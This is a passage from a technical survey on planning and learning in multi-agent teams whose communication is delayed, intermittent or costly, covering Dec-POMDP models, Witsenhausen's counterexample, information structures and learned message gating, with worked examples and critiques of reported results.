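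The state two steps earlier contains only the total, x + y. The total is 3 whether x is 1 and y is 2, or x is 2 and y is 1. In the first case u is 3 and v should be 0, but in the second u is 1.5 and v should be 0.75. An agent that kept only Witsenhausen's belief could not tell these cases apart. The lowest expected cost it could achieve is 0.6, compared with 0.375 for an agent that also remembers y.

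An agent can thus use the shared record to learn about the old state and to help work out what its partner has done since. Witsenhausen's claim did not account for the second use.

### What the agents have to remember

No correct summary for longer delays was known until about 2010. In *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011) derived two using their imaginary coordinator, a method they later extended to other patterns of sharing. One summary, which they had already published in *A Structural Result for Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (2010), is a joint belief about the current state and everything the agents have not yet shared. The other combines Witsenhausen's belief about the old state with the rules the agents have followed in the last n − 1 steps. In the counterexample, Witsenhausen's belief lacks the value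 of u that agent 2's rule gives for the known y.

Neither summary grows with the length of the mission. For a delay of one step there are no recent rules to add, so Witsenhausen was right in that case.

Kurtaran had proposed a different summary in 1979, but proved it only for the last step of the mission. Nayyar and colleagues consider the rest of his proof incomplete. They could neither repair it nor find a counterexample.

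A single decision maker's belief depends on the actions it has taken, not on the rule used to choose them. This property, called the separation of estimation and control, lets a planner choose one action at a time. In a team whose messages arrive n steps late, what an agent should believe about its partner's recent actions depends on the partner's rule. *Separation result for delayed sharing information structures* (Mahajan, 2011) traces the difficulty to signalling, in which an agent choosing an action has to consider how its partner will interpret it. The paper still recovers a weaker form of separation, because once everyone knows the actions taken n or more steps ago, the rules that produced them no longer matter.

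Long delays remain hard to plan for even with a summary of fixed size. In the tiger problem, each agent needs one of three actions for each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n private sounds, so it has 3 to the power of 2ⁿ possible rules.

| Delay in steps | Rules per agent | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 6,561 | 43 million |
| 4 | 43 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

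The same method covers teams that share everything at fixed intervals. An earlier approach chose all the rules up to the next exchange at once, whereas Nayyar and colleagues choose them one step at a time. If the tiger agents exchanged everything every three steps, a planner choosing all the rules at once would have to compare about 4.8 million pairs of plans. A planner choosing step by step compares 9 pairs, then 81, then 6,561, although it has to repeat the later comparisons for each belief the team might reach.

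### Delays that vary

In a wireless network the delay is rarely fixed. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis, in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays* (2008), suppose that all the observations arrive before the agents must act with probability p, and otherwise arrive late. The value of a joint action becomes

R + p × F₀ + (1 − p) × F₁.

F₀ is the expected future reward if the observations arrive in time, and F₁ is the expected future reward if they arrive one step late. When the observations arrive in time, the agents look up a joint action for the new joint belief. Otherwise, each agent uses the rule β it took from the previous belief to choose an action based on its own observation.

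This calculation is exact if messages are never more than one step late. During a longer outage, the agents fall back on a method like Dec-Comm's, choosing actions using only common information until an exchange succeeds.

The experiments used a maze in which two robots must reach the same corner and then both declare that they have arrived. A correct joint declaration earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 1 point per robot. A plan made for perfect communication did badly when messages were always late. A plan that assumed messages arrive on time half the time (p = 0.5) did well at every value of p that Spaan and colleagues tested. In this maze, assuming a mediocre link was therefore the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know how good the link will be. Delays hardly mattered in other problems. On a small grid with a horizon of 20, the plan's value differed by less than 0.1 between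 messages that were always late and messages that were always on time.

The method needs every agent to know whether the exchange succeeded. Otherwise, one might follow the plan for success while another follows the plan for failure. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) defines a model without this assumption. Each link between two agents has its own random delay, which may last several steps and which the agents can't observe. A sender therefore doesn't know whether its partner has received the message yet, and the two can't be sure what they both know.

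### Taking the route with a signal

Spaan and colleagues also let the probability that a message arrives on time depend on the state. In a smaller version of the maze, the robots could reach the corner clockwise, at 0.1 points per move, or counter-clockwise, at 0.15.

| Where messages arrive on time | Route the robots took | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Clockwise | 5.73 |
| Nowhere | Clockwise | 2.61 |
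| Everywhere except on the clockwise route | Counter-clockwise | 5.22 |

When only one side had a signal, the robots went there despite the higher penalty for moving. Because the formula includes the value of future exchanges and p now depended on where the robots went, the planner found this detour without anyone programming the robots to look for a signal.

### A shared blackboard

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* builds a more general model around this dependence. Al-Husseini and colleagues had in mind ships and aircraft in areas where jamming disrupts communication. Their semi-decentralised POMDP, or SDec-POMDP, adds one element to a Dec-POMDP, a distribution F over the time τ until each agent can next share information. F can depend on the state and the agents' actions.

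An agent is connected when its τ is 0. It copies its whole memory to a shared blackboard and reads what the other connected agents have put there. The connected agents then follow a joint policy that uses what is on the blackboard. An agent whose τ is above 0 stores only its own actions and observations, and follows its own local policy. In a team of three, for example, two agents may act as one decision maker while the third is out of range. Sharing, when possible, is instant and free of errors.

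The name comes from semi-Markov processes, but here the random quantity is the time between opportunities to share, not the time between decisions.

The robots in the 2008 maze chose their route for its signal, so their actions affected their later ability to communicate. Al-Husseini and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they write that actions have no such effect in earlier models of costly, delayed, noisy or intermittent communication. The SDec-POMDP does go further than earlier models, because it lets some agents be connected while others are not and allows exact planning for long periods without contact.

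### Older models as special cases

The SDec-POMDP contains several familiar models:

- If no agent ever uses the blackboard, it is a Dec-POMDP.
- If every agent is always connected, it is a POMDP with one controller.
- If every agent writes to the blackboard at once but can read only what was there k steps ago, it is a model with a fixed delay of k steps.
- A Dec-POMDP-Com, with its costly messages, fits in because Seuken and Zilberstein had shown how to turn one into a Dec-POMDP.

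Al-Husseini and colleagues also give translations in the opposite direction and call the models equivalent, but the translations cannot always be efficient. An efficient translation of every SDec-POMDP into a POMDP with one controller would put NEXP-complete problems in PSPACE, which most complexity theorists think impossible. The paper's translation adds whole histories to the set of observations, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

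Planning for an SDec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, like planning for a Dec-POMDP. It is at least as hard because the model includes every Dec-POMDP, and it stays in NEXP because a plan that also covers the blackboard is still at most exponentially long. The new model makes it more convenient to describe a team with patchy communication, but any saving in computation has to come from features of the particular problem.

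### Searching two kinds of history

The exact solver for SDec-POMDPs, recursive small-step semi-decentralised A\* (RS-SDA\*), builds on the small-step search by Koops and colleagues. That search extends a partial plan one action at a time, guided by an optimistic estimate.

RS-SDA\* sorts the possible histories at each step into two groups. When the agents are connected, it picks a joint action for each joint history. When they aren't, it picks each agent's action based only on that agent's own history. It estimates the value of a partial plan by averaging the values for the two groups, weighted by how likely the agents are to be connected. The value for disconnected agents must allow for the chance that they reconnect. Otherwise the estimate could be too low, and RS-SDA\* could miss the best plan.

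Connecting the agents increases the solver's computation in one way and reduces it in others. The solver has more histories to consider, because after eight steps of the tiger problem there are 65,536 joint histories, compared with 512 local histories for the two agents together. But it can merge all joint histories that lead to the same belief, and it can compute the value of a fully connected team by working backwards, as for any POMDP. It stores these values and reuses them throughout the search.

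### What partial sharing gained

Al-Husseini and colleagues adapted four standard problems and added one about medical evacuation, all with two agents. The solver had 20 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each problem. The table compares the best values for teams that never share information, share it only when conditions allow, and always share it.

| Problem and horizon | When the agents can share | Never | When possible | Always |
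|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 | 75 per cent of the time, if both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting, 5 | Both are at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing, 4 | Both are in marked squares | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars, drill sites, 6 | Both are at or next to the same undrilled site | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars, survey sites, 6 | Both are at or next to the same unsurveyed site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
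| Medical evacuation, 7 | One has arrived and the other is one cell away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

The tiger result looks like a clear case of partial sharing earning part of the benefit, but the three figures are not comparable. The description of the problem says that each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.75. For a team that always shares, two agents who have just listened agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. They then open a door and expect 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13 points. If they disagree, they are no wiser than before. With r steps left and no information, such a team can expect

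V(r) = −2 + 0.625 × (13 + V(r − 2)) + 0.375 × V(r − 1).

This holds from r = 4, with V(2) = 5.375 and V(3) = 7.805. It gives 27.22, 30.90 and 34.72 for horizons 8, 9 and 10, which match the table's figures for partial sharing. The same calculation with the benchmark's usual hearing probability of 0.85 gives 60.51, the figure for constant sharing. The gap between 34.72 and 60.51 is therefore the effect of worse hearing, and the test does not show the value of a link that works three times in four.

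The other problems differ mainly in whether the agents can communicate when they need each other's information. In the Mars rover problem, two of the four sites require both rovers to drill at the same time, while a single rover can survey each of the other two. At a horizon of 6, a link near the drill sites improved performance almost as much as constant communication, while a link near the survey sites gave no improvement.

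In firefighting, two agents can share only when they are at the same house, where both have just seen the same fire. They also had little to gain, since even constant sharing improved the result by only 0.09. In box pushing, sharing on the marked squares helped the agents as much as constant sharing would have.

### The evacuation

In the medical evacuation, an aircraft and a ship must jointly pick up a patient and jointly hand the patient over at a hospital. The aircraft's moves succeed with probability 0.95, the ship's with 0.85, and a joint pickup or handover with 0.95. The pickup earns 5 points and the handover 12. Each step deducts 0.3, and the team loses 6 points if an agent attempts a pickup or handover alone. An agent can see whether it has reached its own target but not where its partner is.

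The value for constant sharing at a horizon of 7 matches a mission that needs five moves by each agent and two joint actions, which uses all 7 steps. The team can deliver the patient only if every move and joint action succeeds at the first attempt, which has probability 0.95⁵ × 0.85⁵ × 0.95² = 0.31. Its expected reward is therefore 5 + 0.31 × 12 − 7 × 0.3 = 6.62.

A team without a link has to risk the 6-point penalty or wait until both agents are likely to have arrived, and waiting uses up the time for the handover. With the partial link, an agent that has arrived learns when its partner is one cell away. The link closes once the partner arrives, so the first agent can infer from the lost contact that both are in place. Teams with the partial link achieved 96 per cent of the value of constant sharing.

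The gain depends heavily on the horizon. With 6 steps there is no time to reach the hospital, and all three teams earn about 3.2 points, the reward for the pickup minus the penalty for six steps. With 8 steps there is time for one failure, and the team that never shares earns 8.03, compared with 10.88 for constant sharing. RS-SDA\* ran out of memory at 8 steps, although the evacuation has only 512 states and 3 actions per agent. On the survey-site version of the Mars problem, the search took less than a second for 5 steps and 143 seconds for 6.

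## Which patterns of sharing make planning tractable?

Exact solvers can run out of memory on problems as small as the eight-step evacuation, even when the agents can share some of what they know. But some ways of sharing make planning easier for a whole class of teams. Control theorists identify them by comparing who knows what at each step, called the information structure, with who affects whom.

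### Who is affected, and what do they know?

Suppose two engineers each inspect a different bridge and decide whether to close it. A driver then chooses a route. The engineers' decisions affect the driver but not each other. What the three people know could follow any of three patterns:

- **Classical.** Everyone knows whatever the people who acted earlier knew. The second engineer reads the first one's notes before deciding, and the driver reads both sets.
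- **Quasi-classical.** Anyone affected by an action knows what the person who took it knew. The engineers never exchange notes, but the driver reads both sets.
- **Non-classical.** Someone feels the effect of an action without knowing what lay behind it. The driver sees only which bridges are closed.

A quasi-classical structure is strict if the driver also knows the engineers' decisions, and not just their notes.

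In a longer mission, each agent at each step counts as a separate decision maker, so two agents acting for ten steps count as twenty. If the agents share all their observations and actions one step late, the information structure is strictly quasi-classical, because by the time an agent's action can affect the others, they have learned what that agent knew. With a two-step delay, the structure is usually non-classical, because an agent may see the result of its partner's action before it learns what the partner had observed.

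### An action that doubles as a message

Witsenhausen's counterexample of 1968 shows why non-classical structures are difficult. A number x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees it exactly and adds u₁, which gives x₁. Controller 2 sees x₁ plus random noise with variance 1, and then subtracts u₂. The team wants to minimise the expected value of

k² × u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

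Controller 1 has perfect information but incurs a penalty for acting, while controller 2 can act without penalty but has only a noisy observation. In the classic version, σ is 5 and k is 0.2. If controller 1 does nothing and controller 2 makes the best estimate it can, the expected cost is 0.96, and no other pair of linear rules does noticeably better.

If controller 1 moves every positive number to 4 and every negative number to −4, the average penalty for moving is 0.36. Controller 2 then only has to tell 4 from −4, which it can almost always do despite the noise, so the total penalty is about 0.37. By moving the number, controller 1 also signals its new value to controller 2.

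If controller 2 could also see x₀, the structure would be quasi-classical and controller 1 would have nothing to signal. Controller 1 could do nothing, controller 2 could subtract x₀, and the cost would be 0. When controller 2 cannot see x₀, ordinary dynamic programming does not apply, as *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) points out.

For more than fifty years, no one could characterise the exact solution. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved where linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 0.5, they are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at least a threshold that rises with σ towards 2. The classic version has σ = 5 and k = 0.2, which is far below the threshold of about 1.98 for that σ.

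Lu and Li show that, below the threshold, no optimal rule for controller 1 belongs to a very broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes every rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces. This explains why nobody had found a simple formula. Simple rules may still come close to the optimum.

### Informative observations

Linear rules help only in problems with a suitable form. For Dec-POMDPs with finitely many states, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, combine a suitable pattern of sharing with informative observations. They call observations γ-observable if any two beliefs b and b′ about the state satisfy

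‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ × ‖b − b′‖₁.

The left-hand side adds up the differences between the observations that the two beliefs predict, and the right-hand side is γ times the sum of the differences between the beliefs themselves. A sensor that reports the true state with probability γ, and otherwise a random state, satisfies the condition. Only the agents' combined observations have to be informative, and in a Dec-MDP these determine the state, so γ is 1.

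In the tiger problem, if each agent hears correctly with probability 0.7, γ is 0.4 while both listen. After a door opens, both hear something random, so γ is 0 at that step. The condition must hold at every step, so the usual tiger problem fails it.

When new observations are informative, older ones matter less. Two observers who start with different beliefs but see the same evidence will gradually come to agree, so a planner can keep only the recent part of the common information and lose little. Without such compression, the number of histories to consider grows exponentially however much the agents share, because sharing an observation only moves it from private to common information.

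Liu and Zhang show that neither ingredient is enough alone. With only sharing or only informative observations, even finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, which no agent can improve much alone, is PSPACE-hard. With both ingredients, an algorithm can learn one for several standard patterns of sharing, with time and data bounded by

(A × O)^(C × γ⁻⁴ × log(S × H × O / (γ × ε))) × log(1/δ).

Here A, O and S are the numbers of joint actions, joint observations and states, H is the horizon, ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and C is a constant. The bound is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows with a logarithm of the problem's size. If n is 1,000, the quasi-polynomial expression n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while the exponential expression 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

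This result is still informative only for very large problems. With 9 joint actions, 4 joint observations, 2 states, γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, and assuming C = 1, the exponent for a horizon of 10 is about 297, which corresponds to a memory of 297 steps. The memory becomes shorter than the horizon only when the horizon reaches about 450 steps.

### Why beliefs must not depend on past rules

A planner that works backwards starts with the last step, before it has chosen the rules for earlier steps. It needs the probability of each state and each piece of private information, given the common information. If these probabilities depend on the earlier rules, the planner has to repeat its work for every set of rules the team might have followed.

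The two-site example shows this dependence when agent 1 is silent. If agent 1's policy is never to speak, its silence leaves agent 2's belief that the good site is A at 0.7. If the policy is to speak only when the good site is B, silence raises that belief to 1, and if it is to speak only when the good site is A, silence lowers the belief to 0. The common information is the same in all three cases.

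In Nayyar and colleagues' approach, a coordinator plans for every belief that the team might reach, but there may be far too many to plan for. Liu and Zhang instead require that the common information alone determine the belief, regardless of which past rules led to that information. This holds, for example, when agents share all their observations and actions one step late.

### Paying to share more

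In Liu and Zhang's model, a fixed protocol determines what the agents share. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, let them share more at a cost. Each step has the following order:

1. Every agent observes, and the protocol shares some information automatically. This is the baseline sharing.
2. Every agent chooses what else to share from its private information, including old observations and actions. This additional sharing goes to the whole team and costs κ.
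3. The agents act, and the team earns r.

The team maximises the expected sum of r − κ over H steps. Liu and colleagues classify a problem by its baseline sharing, because the planner has to find the additional sharing as part of the solution. They use four conditions besides informative joint observations. For each of the four, the table shows what can happen if a problem fails that condition but meets all the others.

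| Condition | What it requires | Worst case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-classical baseline | Anyone affected by an action knows what the agent who took it knew, from baseline sharing alone | PSPACE-hard |
| Sharing based on common information | Agents choose what to share using only what everyone knows | NP-hard |
| No record of useless actions | Actions that cannot affect the state are not part of anyone's later information | NP-hard |
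| Sensitive partners | Without any one agent, the others' observations can still distinguish any two beliefs about the state | PSPACE-hard |

The two PSPACE results use the same construction. One agent faces an arbitrary POMDP with poor observations, while a partner sees the state well. Any additional sharing reduces the reward by 1, and the whole mission yields at most 0.5, so the partner never helps. The difficulty therefore comes from problems in which the penalty for communicating is too high for messages to be worth sending.

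The NP-hardness proofs, like the one by Becker and colleagues for independent agents, start from a one-step team problem in which each agent has two options. If agents may use private information when deciding what to share, an agent's choice of which old observation to send can represent its choice of option. If agents may record useless actions, the choice between two such actions can represent it too.

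The condition on partners excludes some familiar problems, such as the meeting problem. Each robot sees only its own position, so its partner's observations can't distinguish between two beliefs about where that robot is. Failing this condition does not make the meeting problem PSPACE-hard. The robots move independently, which makes planning easier in a way these conditions do not use.

### From H steps to 2H

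Liu and colleagues turn a problem that meets the conditions into one that a planner can solve by working backwards:

1. **Separate sharing from acting.** As in Seuken and Zilberstein's conversion, each step becomes two, so H steps become 2H. The agents choose what to share in odd steps and act in even ones. Every plan keeps its value, and the structure remains quasi-classical.
2. **Add the actions that everyone can work out.** If the whole team knows what an agent knew, and knows its rule, the team can calculate its action. The new model adds such actions to the common information if they affect the state. This makes the structure strictly quasi-classical, and the beliefs no longer depend on past rules.
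3. **Restore private information in the odd steps.** The agents still have it, although they may not use it to decide what to share. Including it makes the information develop in the regular way that the planning method needs.
4. **Keep only recent common information.** The planner then works backwards through these shorter histories.

The second change resembles the counterexample of Varaiya and Walrand, in which agent 1 used the shared value y and agent 2's rule to work out the recent action u. Once u is in the record, agent 1 no longer needs the rule. The added record does not raise the best achievable reward, because the agents could already calculate its contents. Writing out the translated policy for every possible history could take exponential time, so the agents calculate the missing actions during the mission instead.

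If the shortened histories predict each reward to within ε_r on average and the next shared information to within ε_z, the plan is at most

4H × ε_r + 4H² × ε_z

below the best one. With H = 10 and both errors at 0.001, that is 0.44, in a mission that can earn at most 10.

### Which patterns qualify?

At each acting step, the planner must still choose all the agents' prescriptions together, which is NP-hard in general. Liu and colleagues therefore add conditions to most of their eight examples of baseline sharing.

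| Baseline sharing | Additional condition |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 shares at once and agent 2 one step late | None |
| One agent controls the state and shares its observations at once, and the others share theirs after a fixed delay | The reward is a sum of terms, each depending on the state and one agent's action |
| No agent affects the state, and all share their observations after a fixed delay | The same |
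| All agents share their observations one step late, with or without their actions | One agent controls the state at each step and the reward is such a sum, or the agents have separate local states, observations, rewards and costs |

When these conditions hold, the planner can find a nearly optimal plan in quasi-polynomial time. If it doesn't know the model, a learning algorithm can find such a plan with high probability, using quasi-polynomial time and data. Apart from its message costs, the same method solves some ordinary Dec-POMDPs in which beliefs do depend on past rules.

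The additional conditions exclude much of what makes teamwork difficult. A reward that is a sum over the agents' actions cannot penalise two agents for opening different doors. If the agents have completely separate local states and rewards, and their states also start out independent, they have nothing useful to tell each other. The last row has one more option, nested observations, in which one agent's observation reveals the next agent's. This option applies when the agents share their observations, and either all or none of their actions, one step late.

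### Trying it on two small problems

Liu and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on the tiger problem and on a meeting problem on a 3 × 3 grid, with 20 random seeds. In the baseline, the agents shared everything one step late, so additional sharing could only deliver the newest observations one step earlier. The table gives average scores after subtracting communication costs. The last column gives the scores when agents share everything at no communication cost.

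| Problem and horizon | No additional sharing | Cost 0.1 per item | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 4 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Tiger, 10 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid, 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid, 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

With a penalty of 0.01 for sharing, being able to share helped clearly in both problems. With a penalty of 0.1, it made no difference on the grid, and the gain of 0.06 in the ten-step tiger problem was smaller than the reported spread of 0.135.

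The algorithm evidently failed to learn a good policy for full sharing on the grid, because its score of 0.15 can't be close to the best possible. Rewards are never negative in this test, so a longer mission should not score less than a shorter one, yet the score fell from 0.48 to 0.15 as the mission got longer. Agents penalised 0.01 per shared item scored 1.25 before penalties, and agents that could share without penalty could have copied them.

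The tiger problem also doesn't satisfy the additional conditions for this baseline, since its reward depends on whether the agents open the same door. But it is small enough that a planner can compare all 81 pairs of rules.

### What if nobody may decide privately to speak?

When agents must choose what to share using only common information, an agent may still send a private observation, but it may not use that observation to decide whether to send it.

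In the two-site example, the agents have no common information that could guide this decision, so agent 1 must either always speak or never speak. With a message cost of 5, always speaking earns 5 and never speaking earns 7. Speaking only when the good site is B would earn 8.5, but the restriction rules out that plan. The best remaining plan is never to speak, so the team gains nothing from being able to communicate.

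In return, silence no longer reveals anything private. Beliefs don't change after it, so the planner doesn't have to consider every rule that could have given the silence a meaning. The communication step also becomes much easier. A robot that may be in any of 16 cells would otherwise have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules for deciding from its position whether to report it, but under the restriction it has only two options, to report or not.

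The team's loss depends on the cost of a message, c. In the two-site example, the loss is 0.7 points when c is 1, 2.1 when c is 3, and 0.3 when c is 9. The loss is small when c is very low because the team can always share, and small when c is very high because even the best unrestricted plan rarely uses messages.

The loss is also small when silence could replace only a few of the possible messages. With ten equally likely sites, an unrestricted agent could stay silent for one site but would still have to name the other nine. The loss from the restriction is then at most 0.9 points, compared with 2.5 for two equally likely sites.

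Agents can sometimes tell from their common information when a report is due. Goldman and Zilberstein's greedy timetable satisfies the restriction, because the robots set the time of their next exchange from the positions they last shared. In the first setting of the two-defender problem, the restriction rules out a policy in which a defender calls only when its entity is under attack. But the defenders can still take turns without communicating, so when each exchange costs 4, the restriction raises their total cost by less than 4 per cent.

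Fixed schedules for sharing information do worst with alarms. Suppose that a fire breaks out on one day in a hundred, only one agent can see it, and the team loses 1,000 points if nobody else finds out. Each message also loses the team 10 points. The team then loses an average of 10 points a day whether the agent reports every day or never, but 0.1 points a day if it reports only when it sees a fire.

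## Can agents learn when to speak and what to say?

Every method described so far relies on a language that the agents already share, and almost every one needs a model of the task. Reinforcement learning can work without either. An agent tries actions, sees what reward follows, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high reward.

In Q-learning, a common form, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, u) of the total reward it can expect after taking action u in state s. If it then receives a reward r and reaches state s′, it moves the estimate towards

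r + γ × max over u′ of Q(s′, u′),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the old estimate was 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 6. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate goes up. Deep reinforcement learning stores the estimates in a neural network. If the agent can't see the state, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, stands in for the history.

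Learning to communicate is harder than learning to act, because a message helps only if the receiver already responds to it. In the two-site example, suppose agent 1 tries beeping when the good site is B. Until agent 2 has learned to go to B after a beep, each beep loses the team c points and gains it nothing, so agent 1 learns to stop beeping. Agent 2 then has no beeps to learn from. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) call this a joint exploration problem.

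### Learning what a partner's words mean

*Learning to Communicate in Decentralized Systems* (Allen, Goldman and Zilberstein, 2005) studies an easier case in which the agents lack only a shared language, since each uses its own vocabulary. They know the Dec-MDP's model, have a plan for acting once they understand each other, and can send messages without penalty.

A translation τ gives each pair of messages a probability of meaning the same thing. An agent isn't sure which translation is right, so it keeps a belief β over translations and averages them:

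β⁺(σ₁, σ₂) = Σ over τ of β(τ) × τ(σ₁, σ₂).

At each step, the agents report their observations, and each assumes the most likely meaning of what it hears. They choose actions in turn, announce them, and act. Each agent then uses its next observation and the reward to work out what its partner must have seen and done, and corrects its translation of the partner's messages.

Allen and colleagues prove that this leads to the best joint policy for the states the agents later encounter, if the agents have unlimited time and the problem is "suitable". In a suitable problem, whenever an agent misunderstands a message, later evidence makes the true meaning more probable than the mistaken one.

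In a test of the method, two agents controlled pumps and valves in a factory. With 100 words each, the agents learned each other's whole language in about 12,000 steps. After 6,200 steps they knew half of it but had earned only 27 per cent of the eventual reward, so they earned almost three times as much per step in the second half as in the first.

### Training through the channel

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained agents without giving them a model of the environment or a language. One of their two methods, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as another action with its own Q-values. The sender finds out whether the reward was high or low, but not which other message would have worked better.

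Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) provides that hint. During training, the sender's network connects directly to the receiver's, and the message is a real number m. The training algorithm can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the receiver's error changes with m, and use it to adjust the sender to reduce that error. After training, this connection is removed and the agents send only bits.

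The switch from numbers to bits could ruin the code, so DIAL prepares for it by adding noise:

- In training, the receiver gets logistic(m + noise), a value between 0 and 1.
- In use, it gets 1 if m is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 2, so it pushes a message of 0.5 to the wrong side of zero 40 per cent of the time, but a message of 6 only about once in 700. The sender learns to use values far from zero, which survive the rounding. Foerster and colleagues found that this amount of noise was essential for good performance.

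Like DIAL, CommNet, also from 2016, passes gradients through the communication channel. Its agents share their internal states at every step, and each receives an average of them. Agents don't learn to save bandwidth under either method, so later methods add gates, schedules and compression.

### Gates

A gate is a small network that turns what an agent knows into a probability of sending. IC3Net, from 2019, trains its gate with REINFORCE, which makes a decision more likely if the result was better than expected. A decision g changes the network in the direction

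(R − V) × ∇ log π(g | h),

where R is the reward that followed, V is the reward the agent expected, h is its internal state, and π(g | h) is the probability it gave to g.

*Decoupling Communication from Policy* found that IC3Net's gate effectively stays open in fully cooperative tasks. This is reasonable when messages carry no penalty, since sharing everything is then optimal. A gate learns to withhold messages only if sending them is penalised or limited. Gated-ACML (2020) instead compares estimated rewards with and without a message and prunes messages that make little difference. This resembles the myopic rule, but uses learned estimates in place of a model.

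REINFORCE also gives a noisy training signal, because success may come 15 or 20 steps after the gate's decision and have many other causes. In *Early to Share, Late to Save*, Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam (2026) replace this signal with labels they work out afterwards. Two simulated robots follow written directions through buildings reconstructed from photographs. One must walk the whole route, and the other starts halfway along it. Each may send at most 1, 3 or 5 messages per trip.

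The robots first travel without messages, and each step gets a label:

yᵢ = 1 if robot i chose the wrong move while its partner chose the right one, and 0 otherwise.

The gate then learns to predict the label y from the robot's internal state and remaining budget. Training minimises the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability that y = 1. The next table shows how often the robot with the full route stopped within 3 metres of the goal.

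| Team | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| One robot alone | 43.2% | 9.2% |
| Two robots, no messages | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Two robots, unlimited messages | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Two robots, learned gate, 3 messages | 20.1% | 8.9% |

Messages made no clear difference. The gain of 0.2 points in new buildings is within the reported spread between training runs, and in familiar buildings the silent pair did slightly better. Gupta and colleagues wrongly state that 8.9 per cent exceeds the single robot's 9.2 per cent.

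The labels may be part of the problem. They mark the moments when robot i is lost and its partner isn't, but they train robot i's gate to send at those moments, when the useful message would have to come from the partner. The partner's correct move also applies only to the partner's own position, which is half a route ahead.

The gates sent messages mostly in the first three steps, and more often when the robot was confident. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is best to synchronise early, because the learned gate increased the similarity of the robots' internal states by 0.072, compared with 0.020 for random timing. But sending at every step until the three messages ran out increased it by 0.078, and doing so requires no trained gate. Greater similarity also didn't help the robots reach the goal.

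### Taking turns on the channel

If only a few agents can use a channel at once, they also need a way to decide which ones may send. In SchedNet (2019), each agent computes a weight from its observation, and the agents with the highest weights send their messages.

Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, schedule the order of agents instead of limiting their number. Each agent chooses its action after receiving messages from those ahead of it. An agent's place depends on how much more the team is likely to earn if it goes early rather than late. Training also scores each message by how much it raises the receiver's estimate of its own prospects:

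ΔQⱼ(mᵢ) = max over a of Qⱼ(oⱼ, mᵢ, a) − max over a of Qⱼ(oⱼ, ∅, a),

where mᵢ is the message from agent i, oⱼ is what agent j has observed, and ∅ is an empty message. Information that wouldn't improve any decision is supposed to score 0.

This score can penalise a message for truthfully reporting bad news. Suppose the fire that breaks out on one day in a hundred loses the team 1,000 points if nobody responds, and 50 points if somebody does. Without a message, the receiver does nothing and expects −10. A true report of a fire lowers its estimate to −50, so the report scores −40, although it saves the team 950 points. A false "all clear" raises the estimate to 0 and scores +10. As long as the receiver's estimates stay fixed, this part of the training favours the false message. The receiver also learns from real rewards, which should correct its estimates over time, but the two parts of the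 training work against each other.

Amoh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hospital in which three specialists, who each see only the risks in one field, treat 100 patients. The method's reward was between −70 and −30, compared with about −200 for OMD, the model-learning method it extends. They also tested it on four battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of tests based on a computer game. It won 59 to 78 per cent of the time, 13 to 15 percentage points more than SeqComm, an earlier method that also puts agents in order.

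The experiments had no bandwidth limit, and the main comparisons don't include the method without its messages. Removing the value score reduced performance by 12 per cent, and removing the sequence reduced it by 9.1 per cent. The paper gives the same figures for both the hospital and StarCraft, so one set is probably a mistake.

### Fewer bits per message

An information bottleneck penalises a message for everything it reveals about the sender's observations, and rewards it for what it reveals about something that matters. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, use the reward as the thing that matters and minimise

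I(S; M) − β × I(M; R).

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. S is the observations, M is the messages and R is the reward. This measure is only a proxy for the value of communication, because a message can predict the reward without changing any decision, for instance by reporting a target that no agent can reach.

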